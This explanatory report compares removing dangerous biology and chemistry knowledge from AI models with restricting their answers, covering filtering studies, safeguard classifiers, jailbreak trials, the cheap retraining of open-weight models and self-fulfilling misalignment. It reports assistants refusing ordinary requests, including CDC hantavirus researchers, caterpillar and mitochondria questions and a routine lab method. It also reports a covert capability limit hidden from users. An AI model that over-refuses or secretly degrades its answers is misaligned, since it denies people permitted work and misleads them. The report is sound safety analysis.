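The filtered models improved on general subjects because additional general text replaced what the filters had removed. Deleting the removable parameters took out slightly more biology than either filter did, but it also took out far more adjacent knowledge than the narrow filter did. Shilov and colleagues reply that their method keeps more adjacent knowledge than either filter for any given loss of biology. That matters to a developer who needs the biology gone, but a user asking about medicine would still be better off with the narrow filter.

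In one configuration, even with the reserved parameters switched on, the specialists' version predicted biology text as if it had been trained with 85% less computing power. In another, the researchers reserved more hidden units and let biology text adjust some of the shared parameters. That cut the specialists' shortfall to 30%, while the public version's shortfall on biology was 88%. The developer has to choose between a better model for specialists and more thorough removal from the public version.

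### Removing a source instead of a topic

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) confine knowledge according to its source. Some of the model's units, the backbone, are active for all text. The rest form a pool of "sinks". Each source, such as an article or a group of similar web pages, gets a fixed, random set of sinks, and only those sinks are active when the model processes it. In their one-billion-parameter Wikipedia model, each layer had 500 backbone units and 8,000 sinks, and each of about 6 million articles used 100 of the sinks.

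Nobody has to label which facts belong to which article. Every article adjusts the backbone, so other articles keep disturbing a fact that appears only once. Far fewer articles adjust any one sink, so the model learns the fact in the sinks first, and any trace of it in the backbone fades. Facts that many articles repeat build up in the backbone.

To remove an article, the developer leaves its sinks off. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with fill-in-the-blank questions, checking whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. With the sinks off, the model lost most facts found only in that article and kept those that also appeared in other articles, much like a model retrained without the article. Two ordinary unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate. The model kept its general abilities, averaging 56.0% on four standard tests,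 compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

In a second experiment, the researchers treated the seven Harry Potter books as a single source. With its sinks turned off, the model behaved like one that had never been trained on the books, and it was just as slow to relearn them. Further training reversed ordinary unlearning within ten steps.

This is close to ideal for a publisher who wants one book removed. It works less well for a dangerous topic, because a dangerous fact that appears in several sources would survive. The developer must also define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues have no solution for a later request that cuts across them. It is also unclear how an assistant would use the knowledge in its sinks. In the experiments, the researchers told the model which article's sinks to switch on, but an assistant would have to work that out from the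 user's question.

### How far these methods are from a working assistant

Roland and colleagues tested removable parts on larger models. They added a separate module to each layer for each of four specialisms, so one training run could yield 16 versions, one for each combination of modules. The versions closely matched separately filtered models at sizes up to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, the loss on removed topics increased while the loss on everything else stayed small, which is encouraging. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text and did not test them after conversion into chat assistants. They also expect that building the method into a production system would take considerable effort.

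*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real product because it starts from three existing open-weight models, two with 26 and 35 billion parameters. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which every layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers added eight new experts to each layer, copied from the ones the router chose unusually often for biosecurity text. They trained the new experts on biosecurity text and the old ones on general text, and trained the router to tell the two kinds of text apart. They then cut out the new experts and used a light round of unlearning to remove biosecurity knowledge left in the rest of the model. Finally, they put the new experts back, trained the whole model on example instructions, and cut the new experts out again to make the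 public version.

The table shows results on the WMDP biology questions and the general MMLU exam after that last round of training. The ordinary model had the same instruction training but no added experts.

| Model | Exam | Ordinary | Specialists' version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | WMDP | 84.0% | 81.7% | 42.8% |
| | MMLU | 82.2% | 80.7% | 78.7% |
| Intern-S2 | WMDP | 84.5% | 78.6% | 55.0% |
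| | MMLU | 84.8% | 84.1% | 82.5% |
| Gemma 4 | WMDP | 78.8% | 76.4% | 41.3% |
| | MMLU | 74.9% | 73.9% | 70.5% |

The specialists keep nearly all the knowledge, and the public version loses between two and five points on the general exam. The loss is much larger in biology. Before the instruction training, Qwen3.5's public version had lost 5.2 points on MMLU. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall. Even at the lower share, Qwen3.5 would have lost about 20 points on those subjects (5.2 × 0.57 ÷ 0.15) and less than three on the others. Some of the ten, presumably including virology, overlap with the topic the researchers meant to remove. Still, these models have far more knowledge than the ones in the filtering experiments, and the result fits the suspicion that a capable model has more adjacent knowledge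 to lose.

An ordinary unlearning method left Qwen3.5's MMLU score unchanged, but the forgetting didn't last. The unlearned model's WMDP score climbed from 44% back to 78% during the same instruction training, which excluded life-science examples. Removing experts held up better, although the score of Intern-S2's public version still rose from 30% to 55%.

None of these studies tested the public versions on ordinary users' questions, such as those about antibiotics. A developer who keeps a specialists' version also has to protect it from theft, because it is a complete, working model that still has the dangerous knowledge.

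## Keeping the knowledge and restricting the answers

The developer of a hosted model can leave the model's knowledge of virology and toxicology intact and restrict its answers instead. The assistant can then answer a question about flu jabs from what it learned in training, while the developer tries to block only requests that look dangerous. Users still lose some answers because the assistant also refuses some harmless requests.

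### How an assistant can answer most questions on a subject

With trained refusal, the developer decides which requests within a subject the model should answer and which it should decline, then trains it on examples of both. The model can learn to explain how nerve agents affect the body and how doctors treat the victims, but decline to describe how to make the agents. When a request is partly harmful, it can also answer only the harmless part.

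A safeguard classifier scores an exchange, and the system stops the exchange if the score is above a cut-off. Because the classifier is separate from the assistant, the developer can retrain it without changing what the assistant knows.

Anthropic's researchers built classifiers from a list of rules in ordinary language, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call a constitution. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The forbidden ones include buying, purifying and mass-producing restricted chemicals. The researchers then trained the classifiers as follows:

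1. A language model with no training in refusal wrote questions on the permitted and forbidden subjects, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Software translated and reworded these examples, so that the classifiers would recognise the same content in many forms.
3. The researchers added a large pool of ordinary, harmless requests and answers.
4. One classifier learned to judge what the user writes. Another learned to judge the assistant's answer as it appears, and can cut it off partway through.

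A classifier trained only on forbidden chemistry might treat every mention of a solvent as a warning sign. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of permitted subjects essential for limiting over-refusal.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's systems first use a fast classifier to decide whether content is related to biology. A second classifier, which uses more compute, examines the content only if it is. A question about flu jabs can therefore trigger the first classifier and still get an answer.

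### What classifiers cost in answers and computing

Sharma and colleagues designed their first version to withstand attack, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. They invited 405 people to try to get past it, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a method that drew detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

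For the next version, the researchers greatly lengthened the list of permitted subjects, varied the training examples more and reset the cut-offs. Under the same rules on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. They also stopped more of the attacks collected from the first trial, though nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new classifiers. Most of the first classifiers' 44% refusal rate therefore came from how they were built, and the researchers could reduce it without weakening the protection.

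The paper's headline figure is lower because it comes from rules that covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues compared refusal rates with and without the classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from free and paying users. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but the system stopped 95% of a set of artificial jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers.

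Nineteen conversations are too few to show which subjects are most affected. The increase in wrong refusals was more noticeable when the researchers looked at chemistry questions separately, so a chemist would find the assistant more restrictive than it is on average.

The classifiers also added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this by applying a cost per token to a random sample of real queries, assuming an efficient setup. Unlike data filtering, which a developer pays for once before training, classifiers add to the cost of every question, including those unrelated to the restricted topic.

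Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reduced this computation considerably. In their final system, a linear probe first read the assistant's internal activity, which took almost no extra computation because the assistant produces that activity anyway. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combined the two scores. The table compares this system with three other designs.

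| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attack queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier if needed | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

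A serious weakness is a method that gets the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The researchers found only one in the final system, so the rate of such weaknesses is very uncertain. They measured the system's refusals during a month-long "shadow deployment" beside Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system typically scores real traffic without blocking anything.

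The refusal rate on ordinary queries fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the earlier system in the table to 0.05% for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the previous year's 0.38%, which suggests a more than sevenfold improvement. That comparison is less fair because the older figure is a share of conversations, the newer one is a share of queries, and the two systems enforced different rules. Part of the saving in computing also left users worse off, because the final system refused more ordinary queries than the two intermediate designs. Some of the refused queries may have been dangerous, in which case the final system mistakenly refused fewer than 0.05%.

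The compute figure of 3.5 is relative to the earlier classifiers, not to the assistant. If those classifiers added about as much compute as Sharma and colleagues estimated for theirs, the new system would add less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

Even a refusal rate of 0.05% can be a nuisance to a small group. The imaginary assistant, with 1,000,000 conversations a day and one query in each, would refuse 500 queries a day. If these all fell among the 10,000 questions about pesticides, chemistry homework and similar subjects, the assistant would refuse one such question in 20, and a pharmacist who asked four a day would be refused about once a week. The probe may make this worse, since Cunningham and colleagues found that it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

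Determined users have nevertheless got past safeguards of this kind on all the leading assistants.

### When the restrictions reach too far

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of how AI companies handle questions about biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI's executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't say "no" too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. Origo, a Hungarian news site, reports that OpenAI's leaders were reluctant to have the models refuse large numbers of biology questions because health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers. But answering more freely was also risky. According to The Decoder, hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and employees thought a high-school biology student could follow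 some of the replies.

Anthropic tends to apply strict thresholds to dangerous biology requests even if that blocks some legitimate ones, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The Journal's investigation included an example of how this can hinder legitimate work. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, summarises it as Claude blocking researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) during a hantavirus outbreak. Origo puts it more mildly, saying that Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered the researchers in working with information about a pathogen.

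The outbreak was presumably the one aboard a cruise ship that spring. Axios' *Hantavirus response raises readiness concerns* (2026) describes a slow federal response and public health experts' worries about layoffs and leadership turnover at agencies including the CDC. An agency that has lost staff has more use for an assistant and fewer people to do the work when the assistant stops helping. Such questions have a tiny share but a very large weight in the formula for estimating loss, and a random sample of 5,000 conversations would probably contain none of them.

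*Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, a post by pell on the forum Hacker News during the outbreak, describes a similar case. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't answer when asked how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine. The user instead saw a notice that its safety measures "occasionally pause normal, safe chats", with an offer to use an older model. One user's report can't show how often this happened, but CDC staff might well have asked the same question.

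Complaints became much more common in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If its safeguards flag a request, the system switches to a less capable model, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic had said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). The day after the launch, Claburn (2026) reported in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* that customers couldn't get answers to harmless questions, a problem that had already annoyed security researchers after earlier releases. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz complained that ordinary cancer terminology set off the safeguards.

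Anthropic disabled Fable 5 later that month after a US export-control order, and the complaints resumed when it returned. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) describes users' screenshots, including one of a flagged question about mitochondria. The notice in that screenshot said the safeguards "may flag safe, routine coding, cybersecurity or biology work".

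People post screenshots of absurd refusals but not of ordinary answers, so the screenshots are weak evidence of how common the problem was. Anthropic's ceiling of 5% of sessions is better evidence. It is 100 times the 0.05% in the classifier study, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. A developer with accurate classifiers can still interrupt many people if it decides to restrict most of a field.

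Users lose less when a flagged conversation falls back to a weaker model than when it is refused. Suppose, with invented figures, that the stronger model answers 90% of questions satisfactorily and the weaker one 85%. In 20 flagged conversations, refusing would lose 18 good answers and falling back would lose one. The gap between the models is probably wider for difficult research, which is the main reason to choose the stronger one.

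In August, Anthropic loosened the restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing, so users could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the company had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts before retraining and testing it. Patients and students got most of their answers back within two months of the launch, but many professional biologists and drug developers did not, because questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5.

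### The same model with lighter safeguards for vetted users

A developer can reduce the loss to professionals by checking who they are and relaxing the safeguards on their accounts. Unlike building a separate model for specialists, this requires no further training, because vetted users and the public use the same model. For example, according to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, but Fable 5 is meant for the general public and Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. OpenAI has programmes that give approved researchers and organisations fewer automated restrictions with additional oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*.

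A developer can relax safeguards in one field without relaxing them in another. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's restrictions in August, it was still promising to develop trusted access for advanced biology.

Vetting also takes time. The CDC would pass any reasonable check, but an outbreak can begin before it has applied. For vetted access to work in an emergency, the developer has to approve hospitals and public-health agencies beforehand and make sure that the people on duty have the right accounts. The retired vet and the journalist would find it as hard to get approved as they would for a specialists' model, but they lose less because the public version still has the knowledge and answers them unless the safeguards block the answer.

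Some applicants will also lie. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes five worrying cases from an Anthropic report on misuse between November 2025 and September 2026. In one, users wanted help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more virulent. The users appeared to be civilian scientists, but Anthropic found that the work would be done at a military facility. It banned the accounts and informed government authorities, but the same people kept trying to return.

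The case shows that a plausible research project isn't enough to justify giving someone lighter safeguards. The developer has to check the institution and monitor how people use the access after granting it.

### Removal and restriction compared

| | Removing the topic | Restricting the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who loses answers | Everyone who asks about the topic, and some people who ask about adjacent subjects | People whose harmless questions look dangerous |
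| Correcting a mistake after release | Usually needs more training; search can restore part of the knowledge | The developer can change the rules, the cut-off or the classifier |
| What the user sees | Often a wrong answer that looks like any other | Usually a refusal or a notice, if the developer chooses to show one |
| If the parameters leak | Most of the ignorance remains | The knowledge is there, without the classifiers or account checks |

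When the subject is broad, users lose far fewer good answers to restriction than to removal. In the earlier example, removing medicine lost 37,500 good answers a day. A classifier that wrongly blocked one medical question in 20 would lose about 2,100 a day (50,000 × 0.85 × 0.05).

For a narrow topic, restriction could lose either more or fewer good answers than removal. In the same example, removing nerve-agent chemistry lost 260 good answers a day, 60 on the topic and 200 on adjacent subjects. Suppose a classifier blocked half of the questions about nerve agents, losing 40 good answers. If it also blocked 2.6% of the adjacent questions, it would lose another 220 or so, matching the loss from removal. At the rate of one in 20 that the pharmacist met, it would lose considerably more. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a developer shouldn't assume restriction loses fewer good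 answers without measuring wrong refusals on adjacent subjects.

The strongest argument for restriction is that the developer can correct it. Anthropic restricted Fable 5 too heavily, then removed most of the unnecessary biology fallbacks in about two months. If it had left biology out of the training data and later found that the model couldn't explain mitochondria, it would have needed to train the model further or start again.

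But a developer that can easily correct a rule can also easily weaken it. It may loosen its classifiers because customers are complaining or a competitor's model refuses less, and the public may not find out. OpenAI's reported instruction not to say "no" too often may have been good for health researchers, but it also shows that safeguards can depend on executives' current priorities. Removing a topic commits the developer for the life of the model, which may be an advantage if the knowledge is dangerous enough.

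Developers are also more likely to hear about mistakes that users can see. Someone who gets a warning after asking about caterpillars can complain, reword the question or look elsewhere, but someone who reads an invented answer about botulism has no reason to do any of these.

That advantage disappears if the developer hides the restriction. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less effective at helping people develop advanced AI models, and did not tell the people affected. According to the technology news site Silicon Canals, Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and kept it secret because a visible restriction would help people work out which wordings avoid it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".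 Anthropic promised within days to make the safeguard visible, and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff," in a statement quoted on the software developer Willison's blog (2026).

A hidden restriction leaves users in much the same position as removal does, because they can't tell whether a poor answer is the best the model can give. Even a notice may not tell them how the restriction works. After Fable 5's launch, some observers suspected that the safeguards also considered a user's profile and past conversations, according to ilSoftware.it, and Anthropic did not publish full technical details.

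Restriction is weakest if the model's parameters leak. Sharma and colleagues tested several levels of protection on a random sample of the prompts from their first trial. A model without refusal training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This rate was probably so low because the attackers had changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards. Refusal training reduced the rate only to about 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. Nearly all of the protection therefore came from the classifiers, and someone who stole only the parameters could run the model without them.

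## What developers decided for chemistry and biology

Anthropic considered making its models ignorant of how to produce chemical and biological weapons, but decided against it. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, explained why on the social network X in early 2026. He granted that ignorance would protect against jailbreaks and stolen parameters. But when Anthropic filtered out only text directly about these weapons, the effect on its models' abilities in these fields was relatively small. Broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved them, but probably only by removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science. He wasn't sure the lower risk would outweigh the lost help with beneficial research.

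Wei also expected filtering to work less well as models rely more on research with tools and less on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried to filter that kind of material too, but this didn't give it enough assurance. It relied instead on its safeguard classifiers, which Wei considers a strong defence that the company can adapt to other threats and update when someone finds a new jailbreak.

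Widening a filter makes a model safer but leaves it with fewer good answers, so some width could in principle be worth the loss. Wei's point about tools applies at every width, because the model may be able to look up whatever the filter removed.

Wei's account is good evidence of why Anthropic made its choice, but weaker evidence about filtering in general, because he gave no figures and his claims about tools and about how much science an effective filter would remove are partly predictions.

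### Why Anthropic's 2025 report was more favourable

Only months earlier, Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had concluded that filtering could make a model safer without severely harming its usefulness. When they sampled the documents their filter flagged, they found the kind of material they wanted to remove. Wei's account may be compatible with their conclusion, although it sounds like a reversal.

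The one-third reduction that Chen and colleagues reported was a drop of about three percentage points on a multiple-choice exam. That is a good result for researchers testing whether a filter can reduce dangerous knowledge and spare the rest. It would give little reassurance to a safeguards team that wants to know whether the model could still help someone make a weapon, because the filter left two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place. The exam also tested only recall, so a model might do badly on it and still do well on a long research task during which it can read papers.

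Chen and colleagues describe their model as medium-sized, and even without a filter it scored only a little above guessing. Anthropic may since have found that more capable models work out more of the missing material from what remains. That would explain the small effects Wei described, but it is speculation, and the public experiments on small models suggest the opposite.

The alternatives to filtering had also improved. Chen and colleagues compared a filtered model with an unfiltered one, while Wei was comparing filtering with classifiers, which by early 2026 refused very few ordinary queries. Filtering could have worked as well as the 2025 report suggested and still have been a worse choice than classifiers.

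In its later post on an off switch for dual-use knowledge, Anthropic acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. At the time, no Claude model used the removable modules described in the post, and Anthropic wasn't sure any ever would.

### The measurements Wei didn't give

Kyle O'Brien, first author on the 2025 study that filtered biological threats out of 6.9-billion-parameter models, welcomed Wei's account but thought it gave too little detail to change anyone's mind about filtering. He wanted to know how much adjacent knowledge the models lost for each reduction in dangerous capability. Without that ratio, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether "much less useful for science" means a model struggles with virology or with school chemistry.

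He also asked what kind of filter Anthropic had used, since a simple word list removes far more harmless text than a filter with several stages. He wanted to know, too, whether the company had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones from neighbouring subjects, or trained the model on extra safe material afterwards. In O'Brien's own experiments, replacing the flagged documents with general biology made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. If Anthropic skipped this step, its broad filters may have looked more damaging than necessary.

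O'Brien also asked about the tests. Textbook-style exams and expert-designed, multi-step tasks can produce different results for the same filter. He wondered whether Anthropic had run all these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

As a counterexample, O'Brien pointed to his own models, whose scores on dangerous questions fell almost to the level of guessing with no notable loss on biology exams. He took this as a sign that a model can keep a college-level understanding of biology without the dangerous parts, though he expected crude filters to struggle to separate the two that precisely. But Wei was worried about losing help with scientific research. A model of about 7 billion parameters trained on a modest amount of text is a poor research assistant even without data filtering, so comparing filtered and unfiltered versions can't show how much help a working biologist would lose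 if a leading model were filtered.

To settle the question, researchers would need to train pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several much larger sizes. O'Brien said that EleutherAI and another group, Geodesic Research, wanted to do this but lacked the computing power. One of his training runs took about 15,000 chip-hours, or about $60,000 at $4 an hour. Because the cost grows with both model size and the amount of text, a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $6 million, and the comparison needs at least two models. A company like Anthropic can afford that far more easily than the researchers who would publish the results.

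### Why the answer can differ for open-weight models

O'Brien thought this trade-off was open to reasonable debate only for closed models such as Claude, which have other safeguards. In the earlier example of a hosted model, a classifier missed 10 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and removing the topic stopped seven of those 10 because search found the missing information for only three. If the same people instead downloaded the model and ran it without a classifier or trained refusals, all 1,000 requests would succeed with the knowledge left in, and removing it would stop 700. The figures are invented, but they show how removal can stop a hundred times as many dangerous requests on an open-weight model, even when ordinary users lose the same amount.

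The assumption that people can strip out the safeguards is realistic. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra reports that her team tested several open-weight models and found that they were comparable in capability to the leading models and that their safeguards were cheap and fairly trivial to remove. She adds that getting information from a model is only one small step towards an attack, because the attacker would still need to obtain materials and then build, test and release the agent. Removing the topic therefore prevents less harm than the number of blocked requests implies, on either kind of model.

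In 2025 the researchers were more confident that filtering could provide the missing protection. Announcing O'Brien's study, the University of Oxford (2025) quoted his co-author Stephen Casper as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which took part in the study, said filtering was more than ten times as effective as defences added after training.

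By autumn 2026, O'Brien worried that the paper had been too optimistic. He now considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models, because attackers can still retrain them or supply the missing documents. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* estimates that one of the training attacks in his study would cost around $50 in chip time for an attacker who already had a suitable dataset and the skill to use it. If other defences can be undone for a few dollars, making filtering ten times harder to undo adds little protection.

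O'Brien also changed his mind about his paper's suggestion that an attacker with a search tool would gain little from the model. He now thinks he had been picturing the chatbots of mid-2025. He knows how to program, yet he gains a great deal from having Claude run his experiments around the clock. An attacker with the right papers could presumably benefit from a capable assistant in the same way.

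This weakens the case for filtering open-weight models, but it doesn't make refusals or classifiers more effective on a computer the developer doesn't control. A developer who can't accept the remaining risk may have to host the model instead of releasing its weights, and then Wei's reasoning applies again. Removable modules might eventually offer another choice. In a press release, AE Studio (2026), which developed them with Anthropic, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such research may be a promising way to make open-weight models safer. AE Studio has an obvious interest in the method, and Amodei's statement is tentative.

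Filtering an open-weight model can also take answers away from people who turned to it because a hosted assistant had refused them. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), two researchers asked several models to explain a routine laboratory method for separating a patient's cells from the microbes in a clinical sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Opus 5 and the open-weight models answered. One of the researchers, an expert in the method, scored the best answers from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for Opus 5. This was a single question, graded by the person who wrote it. But if the developers of Kimi and DeepSeek had applied a broad biology filter, the researchers might have had no good answer after Opus 5.5 refused.

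### What the companies disclose

OpenAI has said more than most developers about filtering weapons-related material from training data. According to the document it published with its 2025 open-weight model, as quoted by Fortune, it removed hazardous biosecurity material by reusing the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that it had built for GPT-4o. So OpenAI had also filtered the data for GPT-4o, a hosted model that had other protections.

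That statement identifies the subject and origin of the filters. It doesn't give the amount of text they removed, how much of it was harmless, or how the removal affected ordinary questions about infection or medicines. A clinic choosing between downloadable models would most need to know the effect on ordinary questions. A researcher told Fortune that the large companies avoid describing their pretraining because of competition and copyright risks.

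OpenAI's hosted models still contain a great deal of biological knowledge, whatever the company filters now. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of the flagship model that OpenAI released that November, including a version without biological safeguards. The model performed very well across SecureBio's benchmarks. An early version with its classifiers switched off rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, and before the public release, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. OpenAI evidently depends on restricting answers, and it could correct a weakness in the model's refusals without a new pretraining run.

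Anthropic describes its data much more vaguely. In the system card for Claude Opus 4, its public account of how it trained and tested the model, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification. Classification could mean removing anything from spam to weapons research. Anthropic uses almost the same words for the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5. It is more specific about other protections. Opus 4 was the first model it released under a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, and in its report on them, Anthropic sorts the measures into defences against jailbreaks and security for the model's parameters. Neither category includes removing knowledge from the model, which fits Wei's account.

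The public evidence about weapons is even weaker for Google and Meta. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites the papers on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, both open-weight families, as examples of how common filtering is in released models. The citation doesn't show whether either company removed text about biological weapons specifically, or how much useful biology was lost with it. For its hosted models, Google DeepMind seems to take much the same approach as its rivals. It too vets users who want access to advanced capabilities and monitors account activity, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

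### Suppressing a topic during training

If a filtered model is too easy to retrain, a developer could try to make it resist learning the topic. DETER, which Glarou and Jaggi tested on medicine in November 2026, is one such method. They first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. The model then trained normally on the rest, except that after every 50 steps it took one step in the opposite direction, which made it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Unlike filtering alone, these backward steps also counteract the medicine that a model picks up from documents the filter missed.

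Glarou and Jaggi then simulated an attack by training each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows how much text that took and how much worse each model had become at biology questions before the attack. A higher biology figure means a larger decline.

| Parameters | Medical text needed: filtering alone | Medical text needed: with suppression | Biology loss: filtering alone | Biology loss: with suppression |
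|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, which is encouraging for using the method on bigger models. But 2.09 million tokens is still very little text. It equals about 300 research papers of 7,000 tokens each, or roughly 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Finding that much text would hardly delay an attacker with access to a medical library, but it might be harder for a subject with few detailed documents.

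Suppression also harmed biology performance more than filtering alone did at every model size. The extra harm was smallest in the largest model, perhaps partly because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for it. In that model, suppression harmed biology performance less than filtering individual medical tokens, which had a loss of 1.01. Performance on general text barely changed.

These tests measured how well the models predicted text and exam answers, so they don't show what an assistant trained this way would tell someone with a sore throat. Removal also has a drawback specific to open-weight models. A hospital that downloads one may want to teach it the missing medical knowledge, and a method that makes retraining slower for attackers will also make it slower for the hospital.

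### Filtering models that the public doesn't use

Some open-weight models serve only specialists. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot learns from sentences. Biologists use it, for example, to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers have already filtered the training data for some such models. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the data for ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins, and the data for Evo 2, a model of genomes, excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants.

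For that study, researchers at UK AISI and elsewhere trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, compared with 99% as much for other proteins. The 36% figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%. Most of the effect also came from a single family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to how well the filter worked for any other family.

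Although the filter was selective, further training on the removed families restored the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 in chip time. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that excluded knowledge can return quickly in some cases, and that a model's internal activity may contain dangerous signals that a simple probe can detect. These limits matter because developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's parameters, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards in only 1.4% of biological models other than language models, compared with 95% of leading language models.

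The loss to users is also much easier to limit than it would be for an assistant. People don't turn to a protein model for health advice, and researchers who work on non-viral proteins lose almost nothing. The loss falls mainly on virologists, including those who design vaccines, and they are likely to know what the model is missing. They can restore it as an attacker would, by training the model on the removed sequences, although in the tests this made the model slightly worse at predicting other proteins.

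## Writing about AI risk as the topic to remove

Developers filter out virology because of what people might do with it, but the case for filtering out AI discourse (text about AI systems) is based on what the model itself might do. A developer makes an assistant by training a text predictor to play an AI, and many of the AIs in its training data deceive people, kill people or seize power. Some researchers worry that the assistant will imitate these AIs and become misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developers and users. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

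### Two reasons to remove it

The current discussion began with an essay by Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he suggested that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect, compare remedies on small models and then try the best ones at a large company. He also warned that people should change how they train AI, not stop writing about its risks.

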